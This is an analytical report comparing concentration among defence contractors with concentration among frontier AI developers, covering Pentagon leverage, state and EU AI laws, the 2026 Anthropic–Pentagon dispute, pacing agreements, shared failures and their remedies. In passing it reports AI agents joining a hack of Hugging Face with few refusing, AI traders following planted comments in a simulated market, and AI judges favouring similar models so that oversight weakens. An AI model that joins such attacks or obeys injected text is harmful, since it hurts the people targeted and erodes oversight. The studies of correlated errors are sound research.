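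The five largest defence contractors spend far more on political influence than the nine AI companies. This fits the idea that concentration helps companies capture the government, but doesn't prove it, because the contractors also have far more government business to protect. AI lobbying grew while the number of AI companies was rising.

### What the Pentagon's power rests on

The Pentagon's strongest leverage over its contractors is that they have few other customers. Dubach puts the F-35 alone at 26% of Lockheed Martin's $71 billion in annual sales, or about $18 billion, so even a modest cut in orders would hurt the company badly.

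Federal law also gives the Pentagon information that ordinary customers don't get. When it awards a large contract without competition, the contractor generally has to disclose its costs and certify that the figures are accurate, complete and current. If the figures are wrong, the government can reduce the price. The Defense Contract Audit Agency checks the contractor's books. These rules partly replace competition, which is rare for major weapons.

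The Department of Defense also independently assesses proposed mergers and sends a recommendation to the antitrust agencies, which can require the companies to sell parts of the business or try to block the deal. The department can object on grounds that antitrust law may not cover, such as the risk to a military mission.

The F-35 shows how much a contractor can keep even from its main customer. Maintaining an aircraft requires technical data, meaning drawings, software code and repair instructions. The government normally gets broad rights to this data when it paid for the development, and much narrower rights when the company did. The Pentagon did not secure much of the F-35 data it would later need, because it originally expected Lockheed Martin to look after the aircraft throughout its life. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, called this a serious mistake and said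 it created a "perpetual monopoly".

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, described the consequences in *F-35 Aircraft* (2023). In March 2023 the average F-35 could fly at least one of its missions only about 55% of the time, far below the Pentagon's targets. The GAO blamed a shortage of spare parts, a lack of technical data and heavy reliance on contractors, among other things. More than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair, and military mechanics sometimes lacked the instructions to fix an aircraft themselves.

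The Pentagon has also had trouble using money to pressure contractors. In *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), the GAO reported that all 110 aircraft Lockheed Martin delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days. The contract let the company earn part of its on-time delivery fee for jets up to 60 days late.

The number of aircraft companies doesn't explain this problem very well. If eight companies had been making fighters in 2001, the Pentagon would still have chosen one F-35, and the winner would have controlled the data. The problem depends on what the government asks for while several companies are bidding. The Department of Defense now advises its officials to work out their long-term data needs early in a competition and to consider data rights when they choose a winner. Having fewer companies does make data rights harder to get, because a bidder with no serious rival has little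 reason to offer them.

### Which of these powers exist over AI developers

Governments have only weak versions of most of these powers over AI developers.

| Power over a fighter maker | Nearest equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Being the main customer | Government work was about 5% of OpenAI's revenue and 2% of Anthropic's |
| Disclosure of costs on uncompeted contracts | Usually none, because commercial products are exempt |
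| Audits of the contractor's books | Safety audits under Illinois law from 2028 |
| Advice on mergers from the main customer | Ordinary antitrust review |
| Rights to technical data | A licence to use the model, unless it is open-weight |

The exemption for commercial products is important because the models developers sell to the Pentagon are versions of models they also sell to businesses. The Bulletin adds that the Pentagon increasingly uses "Other Transaction" agreements, which avoid much of the usual procurement procedure. The Pentagon gets new technology faster this way but learns less about what it is paying for.

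AI developers also train their models with private money, so the Pentagon has little claim to the parameters. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* reports that the Pentagon published a guide to acquiring rights in military AI systems in August 2025 and was in a dispute with one of its main suppliers within five months. Having an open-weight model is the closest equivalent to owning an aircraft's technical data. A government with a copy of the parameters can keep running and adapting the model if the developer withdraws, though it can't expect the developer to supply the next version.

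Governments can make laws regardless of how much they buy. An executive order of 2 June 2026 requires American developers to let the federal government examine their newest models before release, according to Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Three US states and the European Union have gone further in writing general rules.

| Law | Starts | Main duties for the largest developers |
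|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers from August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, submit to evaluation by the European Commission |

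The penalties in New York and the European Union differ greatly. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, puts New York's maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. Anthropic took in that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web reports that the European Commission can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model's access to the European market. At Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion a quarter, 3% of a year's turnover is about $2 billion.

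These laws use size thresholds to limit the burden on small companies. SB 53 puts its full duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including revenue from affiliated companies. The RAISE Act also uses a $500 million revenue threshold. A start-up with little revenue therefore has lighter duties, however capable its model is, but the full duties apply if a large company buys the start-up. Consolidation can bring more models under the full duties while reducing the number of companies that have to follow them.

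SB 53's computing threshold is a less reliable guide because most Claude models released in 2026 fall below it, although a developer that has trained even one model above it still counts as a frontier developer. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is low enough to include the best models more reliably.

Rules that apply to only a few companies have problems of their own. SB 53 requires California to publish yearly summaries of incidents without identifying the developers. If only three or four companies could have reported an incident, their competitors will often be able to guess which one did. Illinois's auditors will have very few potential clients, much as aircraft makers have a single buyer. Losing one client could seriously hurt an auditor's business, so it may hesitate to write a damaging report.

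### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

In 2026 the US government tried both its buying power and its legal power on Anthropic. Fried writes that in July 2025 Anthropic had become the first frontier developer with permission to run its models on classified US networks. The dispute began over contract terms that the Pentagon had already accepted, which barred it from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

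In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

The government also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which might have forced Anthropic to drop its restrictions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* points out that this was incompatible with the government's other threat, to blacklist the company. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both essential and too risky to keep using.

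On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving most of them six months. Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the government had previously used only for firms with suspected links to foreign adversaries. He made the formal decision on 3 March. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

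Hegseth had also announced that no military supplier could do any business with Anthropic. That would have hurt Anthropic far more than losing a contract, because many of its customers and partners also work for the Pentagon. But government lawyers backed away from the announcement in court, and it has no legal effect, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*. Contractors could still use Claude for their other work.

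OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that by 1 May, nine weeks later, the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Dubach had expected the cost of switching suppliers on classified systems to be close to prohibitive. It was evidently lower, although the 180-day deadline suggests that replacing Claude was not easy.

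Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled in August that the label was unlawful. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after applying the label, which did not suggest a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

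The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other label in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson objected that the law does not treat a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms as a supply-chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the full court to grant the request.

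Meanwhile, the government had used a different power. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fried explains that Anthropic had no way of checking its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls a few weeks later, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and to give officials access to future models before release. (Since the executive order of 2 June already required early access, by Fried's own account, it is unclear how much Anthropic gave up on that point.)

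### What the dispute shows about leverage

Other companies were ready to replace Anthropic, but not all eight companies on the list were real alternatives. Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle mainly sell software, cloud computing or chips, and Reflection's first model was far behind the leaders. Only OpenAI and Google had models close to Anthropic's in November. If both had insisted on the same restrictions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or use a weaker model.

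The Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic, but Anthropic still kept its restrictions and lost the work. Schneier on Security puts the value of the partnership at $200 million, or about five days of Anthropic's revenue at the time. The export controls threatened much more revenue because they stopped all sales of its two newest models, and Anthropic reportedly made changes within weeks. The comparison is imperfect because the government's demands in June were also easier to accept, but the government seems to have got more from Anthropic through its legal powers than through its purchases.

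Other developers paid attention to the June order. Days later, the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI did so. Customers could use other companies' models while these were unavailable, so the events of 2026 don't show whether a government would shut off the only model of its kind.

Greater leverage does not necessarily improve safety. In February the Pentagon used competition from rivals to pressure a developer to remove its safeguards. A sole supplier might have been able to keep them. Fried argues that letting a supplier do so would give company executives a veto over decisions that belong to elected leaders and military commanders, while Anthropic maintains that a developer remains responsible for how customers use its systems. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the replacement contracts contain weaker protections.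 In July, the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) criticized the Pentagon for releasing no meaningful information about the contracts.

### Agreements to slow down

Four days after the appeals court upheld the label, Anthropic signed the White House accord. The other signatories were Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development.

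In Gan's model, an accord like this does not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from speeding up. But it may make the race safer. If every developer spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though they would race faster. Adding a binding limit on research would cut it to 4%.

In November 2026 the leading developers began to discuss the speed of AI development directly. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse filters. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making models more capable. The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities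 by only two or three days.

Gan's results also suggest that one company can't reduce the risk much by slowing down alone. If one of three developers slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as under a rule that bound all three.

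Altman and Greg Brockman, the heads of OpenAI, proposed something closer to a common rule on the same day as Amodei's announcement. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure. A model's perplexity is lower the better it predicts text.

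Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures four days later and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity was a poor measure because it misses much of what makes a model capable and developers could easily game it. A limit on perplexity would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting text. Even two companies that want to agree need a measure that each can check and neither can get around, and having few participants doesn't give them one.

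A pacing agreement could also violate antitrust law, since the US generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Having three companies instead of eight makes a pacing agreement easier, but by the same formula it also makes price-fixing easier. To check that the others were keeping to a limit, developers would have to share information about their unreleased models and plans, which would also help them coordinate prices. Outsiders would find it hard to verify that the companies' intentions were good. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using their cooperation on pollution controls to delay those controls, and the companies settled.

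Gan notes that the Justice Department weighs the benefits of some joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition, instead of treating such work as automatically illegal. An agreement on safety tests might be allowed, but one to delay better products would be harder to defend. Gan also cites a law firm's warning that even the regular meetings in the White House accord could raise antitrust problems.

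Congress could remove most of the antitrust risk by setting the limit itself, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other. It would need a measure that worked and inspectors who could apply it, and both would be easier with three developers than with eight. But an American law would not bind Moonshot or Alibaba in China. If the American developers slowed down by more than their lead of a few months, the Chinese companies could overtake them.

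## What fails when few developers remain

With fewer frontier developers, fewer companies could cause a disaster, but more people lose service when one of them fails. The number of developers matters less than it seems, because the chance of a disaster may depend more on how much work the models do, and the chance of losing every developer depends on whether they share suppliers and make the same mistakes.

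### Two risks that move in opposite directions

Suppose each of n developers has a chance q of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1%, this is about 3% for three developers and 26% for thirty.

The formula gives a large developer the same chance of causing a disaster as a small one. That is reasonable if disasters come from single decisions, such as releasing a model without proper tests. If they come from what models do in use, the chance grows with the amount of work the models do. Three developers whose models each did ten times as much work as a small developer's might each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, for a combined chance of 27%, about the same as with thirty small developers. One company's agents can already act in large numbers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated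 Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) mentions the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents took part and few refused.

Now suppose each developer has a chance p of being unavailable when its customers need it. If these failures are independent, the chance that every developer is unavailable is pⁿ, which shrinks very quickly as n grows. But some faults affect all of them at once. If such a fault has a chance c, the chance of losing every supplier is:

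c + (1 − c)pⁿ

All n developers fail if the shared fault happens, or if it doesn't but they all happen to fail separately. The probability of this can't fall below c, however many developers there are. The table uses invented values of 1% for q, 10% for p and 2% for c.

| Developers | At least one disaster | All unavailable, no shared faults | All unavailable, with shared faults | Extra work for each survivor if one fails |
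|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10% | 11.8% | – |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1% | 3.0% | 100% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 50% |
| 8 | 7.7% | almost 0 | 2.0% | 14% |
| 30 | 26.0% | almost 0 | 2.0% | 3% |

A second developer cuts the chance of losing everything by almost nine percentage points, a third developer by 0.9 points, and all the others together by only 0.1. With three developers, halving c to 1% would lower the chance from 2.1% to 1.1%, far more than adding another five developers would.

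If developers have equal market shares and each is down 10% of the time, on average 10% of customers are without service, whether there are three developers or thirty. With three, though, each failure affects a third of all customers, and the other two developers need 50% more capacity to serve them. Few developers had that many spare chips in 2026, so customers who tried to switch might have found the other services slow or full.

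### Sole suppliers in defence

More than 300 types of American munitions use small amounts of black powder to ignite stronger explosives, according to The Week's *U.S. production of bullets, shells, and missiles sidelined by explosion*. The only US plant that makes black powder is in Minden, Louisiana. American Rifleman reported that an explosion there on 18 June 2021 forced 15 employees to evacuate. The owner, Hodgdon, closed the plant.

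The rocket-motor company Estes Energetics bought the plant in January 2022, restarted production on 1 June 2023 and shipped its first orders that August (Estes Energetics 2023). The United States therefore had no domestic producer for almost two years. Much of that time went to finding a new owner and rebuilding the plant. The repairs were cheap by military standards. They cost $5.3 million, of which the Pentagon paid $3.5 million, according to *Defense Department Invests to Re-establish Domestic Production of Critical Propellant*, a notice from the Pentagon information service DSIAC.

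The effect on weapons was smaller than The Week's headline suggests. The article, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says contractors used up reserves or imported powder, and gives no example of a munition that ran out. Relying on a single domestic supplier is less dangerous when customers have a stockpile and friendly countries make the same product.

The accident was hardly a surprise given the plant's history. Webster Parish Journal's *Investigation continues at Camp Minden, Goex; many others exist from the past* (2024) lists five explosions there between 1998 and 2006, one of them fatal. The Associated Press (2024) reports that another small explosion followed in late October 2024, injuring no one. In September 2026 the current owner, Voyager Technologies, announced in *America's Only Black Powder Plant Is Back in Production* (2026) that the plant was "producing again", without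 saying when or why it had stopped. The company also says customers can't simply switch to another material, because the military would have to approve each munition again, which can take years and may not succeed.

The F-35 has had problems with a shared component rather than a sole factory. After an engine caught fire on a runway in June 2014, the Pentagon grounded all 97 of its F-35s on 3 July (AVweb, *F-35 Fleet Grounded*). The jets could fly again after about 12 days, but with engine inspections and flight restrictions (Garamone, 2014, *F-35 returns to limited flight, officials rule out Farnborough*).

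A second grounding of the F-35 began on 11 October 2018, after a crash led investigators to suspect a fuel tube in the engine. SpaceWar reported that Lockheed Martin had delivered 320 of the jets worldwide by then, and that Britain paused only some of its flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that 80% of operational F-35s were flying again within four days.

Both groundings were short, and the armed forces had plenty of older fighters to use in the meantime. A similar fault will matter more as the F-35 replaces those aircraft. All three versions of the F-35 use a Pratt & Whitney engine, so an engine fault can ground the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps fleets at once.

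Official counts of suppliers can make a market look more or less fragile than it is. The Department of Defense lists General Dynamics as the only remaining maker of tracked combat vehicles, which seems to leave out BAE Systems, a company with a British parent that builds Bradley fighting vehicles in American factories. The same report says that three sources provide 90% of missiles, but the military can replace one company's missile with another's only if it does the same job and fits the same launcher. The Week adds that only one company makes the rocket motors for the Javelin anti-tank missile, so several prime contractors can still depend on a single parts supplier.

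### When AI services stop

AI services fail much more often than fighter fleets, but usually only for hours. On 10 June 2025, a routine software update cut many of OpenAI's GPU servers off from the network. According to OpenAI, the worst of the outage lasted six hours, and about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed at the peak.

Two failures later that year began at companies that many AI services depend on. On 19–20 October, a fault in Amazon's cloud business disrupted services for more than 14 hours, according to Amazon. It started in the software that tracks network addresses for a database in northern Virginia. The AI search company Perplexity went down, along with many services unrelated to AI, and users sent millions of complaints to the outage tracker Downdetector.

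On 18 November a faulty file crashed software at Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attack and speeds up their traffic. Many people couldn't reach ChatGPT or Claude, although nothing was wrong with either model. Cloudflare restored most traffic in a little over three hours and everything else in just under six.

If two developers were each unavailable for 12 hours a year, or about 0.14% of the time, and their failures were independent, both would be down together for about one minute a year. The shared Cloudflare failure alone affected both developers for more than three hours, nearly 200 times as long. Customers who could reach Claude another way, such as through Amazon's or Google's cloud, may have had less disruption.

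The longest interruption came in June 2026, when the US government's export controls led Anthropic to shut off its two newest models for a few weeks. Three weeks is almost 6% of a year, and 42 times as long as the 12 hours assumed above. The order covered one company, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, so the same government could stop all three. If all remaining frontier developers were in one country, a decision by that country's government to stop them would be part of c.

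### Shared chips and data centres

Developers also depend on the same few chip companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run AI models. Google and Amazon design their own, and Anthropic uses chips from all three, which gives it some protection if one of them can't deliver. But the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of these chips. A war, a blockade or a serious accident that stopped its factories would cut off new chips for every leading developer, and building replacement factories takes years.

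Existing chips would keep working, so customers wouldn't immediately lose today's models. But developers would stop growing and have to choose between serving customers and training the next model. Losing a data centre, by contrast, removes capacity at once, but other sites may be able to take over some of the work.

A developer can depend heavily on one supplier of computing capacity. At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic's contract with SpaceX would account for more than a third of Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026. Cancellation by SpaceX would hurt Anthropic but not OpenAI or Google, so that risk belongs in p. The risk of a stoppage at TSMC belongs in c because it would affect all three.

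### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A wrong answer can be harder to notice than an outage. If a model gives one, a careful customer might ask a second company's model, get the same wrong answer and become more confident in it.

Models from different developers are likely to share mistakes because the developers train on much of the same internet text, use similar model designs and adjust their models with similar human feedback. Tieman and Markou suggest that distillation may make models more alike, since a model trained on another's answers can also learn its errors.

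The largest test, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On another set of 12,032 questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

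Random picking is too low a baseline for how often models make the same mistake, because some wrong options are more likely to be chosen than others. Good models will also appear to make the same mistake if the official answer is itself wrong. One of the hardest questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) included an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". But if every model chooses the same wrong option, it still misleads customers, whatever the reason.

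Manrique and colleagues gave 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law to 15 models, including versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. They conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail together.

That is too strong. The 15 models averaged only about 75%, and some were far behind the best one, so the vote did much better than a typical member. A better comparison is with 15 models that are each right 75% of the time but make mistakes independently. Their majority answer would be right about 98% of the time. By that measure, shared mistakes raised the error rate from 2% to nearly 16%.

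The same study reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and interprets this as the group "knowing" the answer. The figure is almost no evidence of what the models know, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

Questions without a list of options avoid this problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models on cancer-treatment decisions. For 35.7% of the 1,586 questions based on treatment guidelines, all nine models were wrong. The often-quoted total of 42.1% includes unusual published cases, where the answer counted as correct was whatever the patient's doctor had done. Software wrote the questions with help from an AI model, so some of these failures may reflect bad questions. Even so, the chance that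 every model fails can be far higher than the 2% used for c above, and it varies a great deal with the task.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found a floor like c in an experiment on trading. They gave seven models 64 scenarios with different prices, trends and analysts' opinions. For each model, they removed the part of its decision that simply responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value. The remainder is like an error, and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) for an average of N models is:

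(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance for one model, and ρ is the correlation between models, which is 0 if their remainders are unrelated and 1 if they move exactly together. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't, so it sets a floor. The variance for one model was 0.021, and the floor was 0.010. Averaging three models would reduce the variance to about 0.014, but averaging an unlimited number could remove only about half of it.

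Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which every model received the same false information. With ordinary news, models brought prices closer to the true value. When every round included eight comments saying that the displayed value was too high, pricing errors in a market made up entirely of AI traders were five to seven times as large as in one with random traders. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the result partly measures how readily the models follow instructions. The experiment used one family of models at a time, but mixing families would probably not help much if they all relied on the same false report.

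Forecast errors can be highly correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro calls the models a single oracle with noise. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters choose probabilities unrelated to each other or to the events, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of the events happen. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86, so 0.77 doesn't show that the models make similar forecasts.

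Models that agree aren't always wrong, either. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used cases with no single correct answer and found that sixteen models' answers were as varied as those of 1.69 independent voices. Asking one model the same question repeatedly produced as much variety as 1.43 voices. The other fifteen models added little variety, but all sixteen might have been giving sensible advice.

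More capable models seem to share more mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even after accounting for each model's developer and size. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure, and Ross and colleagues found it in trading. If the trend continues, having several frontier developers may protect against errors less than we would expect from their number.

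Models that make similar judgements can harm people even when none of them fails completely. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its AI model rated highest. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers' choices had been independent, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the 20% may have been weak candidates whom careful human recruiters would also have rejected.

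Similarity between models also makes it harder to use one to check another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. A government that used one developer's model to inspect another's could therefore miss mistakes that both models make.

### What the remedies cost

A backup helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the original. The costs below are rough, and the cost of the open-weight reserve is scaled down from Epoch AI's estimate for a one-gigawatt data centre.

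| Remedy | Cost | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second production line for the F-35 | $25 billion or more | Loss of one factory | A fault in the design or engine |
| The same AI model on a second cloud | Small if the customer pays by use | Loss of one cloud | A fault in the model, or its withdrawal |
| A second developer's model | Testing and adapting software | Loss of one developer | Shared mistakes and suppliers |
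| An open-weight model on reserved chips | About $380 million for 10 megawatts | Withdrawal by a developer or a foreign government | Shared mistakes, older abilities |
| Five models chosen for their differences | Running five models instead of one | Some shared mistakes | Most shared mistakes |
| Staff who can do the work without AI | Salaries and regular practice | Faults common to all AI models | Slower work, human error |

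Birkler and colleagues considered two ways to give the F-35 a second manufacturer. The second company could build the aircraft from Lockheed Martin's drawings, which would add about $25 billion to production costs in 2003 dollars, or it could design its own versions of the parts it made, as long as they fitted, which would add about $40 billion. Both figures exclude any savings from competition.

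The cheaper option would reduce p but not c, because both factories would build the same design. Neither option covered the engine, which was at fault in both groundings. The Pentagon had been paying General Electric and Rolls-Royce to develop an alternative engine, but it cancelled the project in 2011 to save money. If some of the jets had used that engine, they might have kept flying in 2018.

A second supplier is much cheaper for an AI customer than for a government buying fighters, because the AI customer doesn't pay the fixed costs twice. A business that uses Claude can keep an OpenAI account and pay almost nothing until it needs the service, since OpenAI's other customers already cover the cost of training. This works only while other customers keep a second developer in business.

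The customer also has to be able to switch developers. A company whose software works with only one model has one supplier, however many developers there are. In the illustrative table, its chance of losing service is 11.8%, and being able to use a second developer would cut that to 3.0%. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, so switching can take far longer than the outage it is meant to protect against. Regularly sending some real work to the second model would reveal most problems in advance, though the answers on that work might be worse.

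If the market could no longer support a second or third developer, a government could pay to keep one going. RAND preferred this to splitting production for aircraft, and had estimated that a minimum viable firm would need $250–500 million a year. If Anthropic spends $8–20 billion a year on research computing, as estimated earlier, a similar subsidy for a frontier AI developer would be at least 16 times as large, before paying any researchers and without adjusting for inflation. It would also do little to reduce developers' dependence on TSMC or the risk that they make the same mistakes.

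Choosing models for their differences costs less but reduces errors only slightly. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models from 20 providers by running pairs of their answers through a file-compression program, which shortens a pair more when the texts are similar. They then chose groups of five models that were unusually different by this measure. On ten sets of test questions, majority votes by these groups were wrong 11.4% of the time, compared with 12.7% for other groups of similar ability, a reduction of about a tenth. The method doesn't require knowing the right answers in advance.

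A stored open-weight model is the closest equivalent to the reserves of black powder that contractors used after 2021. But its user still needs working chips and electricity, and the model will be several months behind the frontier. That lag matters little for summarising documents but a lot for defending against a new kind of cyberattack.

Publishing a model's parameters also increases the first risk. Anyone with enough computing power can run the model, remove its safeguards and use it with no developer watching, so the n in the disaster formula becomes the number of users instead of the number of developers. A government could avoid this by having developers deposit copies of their closed models with a trusted body, for use only if a developer failed or withdrew its service. Each copy would need strong protection against theft, and either the developer would have to agree to the deposit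 in advance or a law would have to require it.
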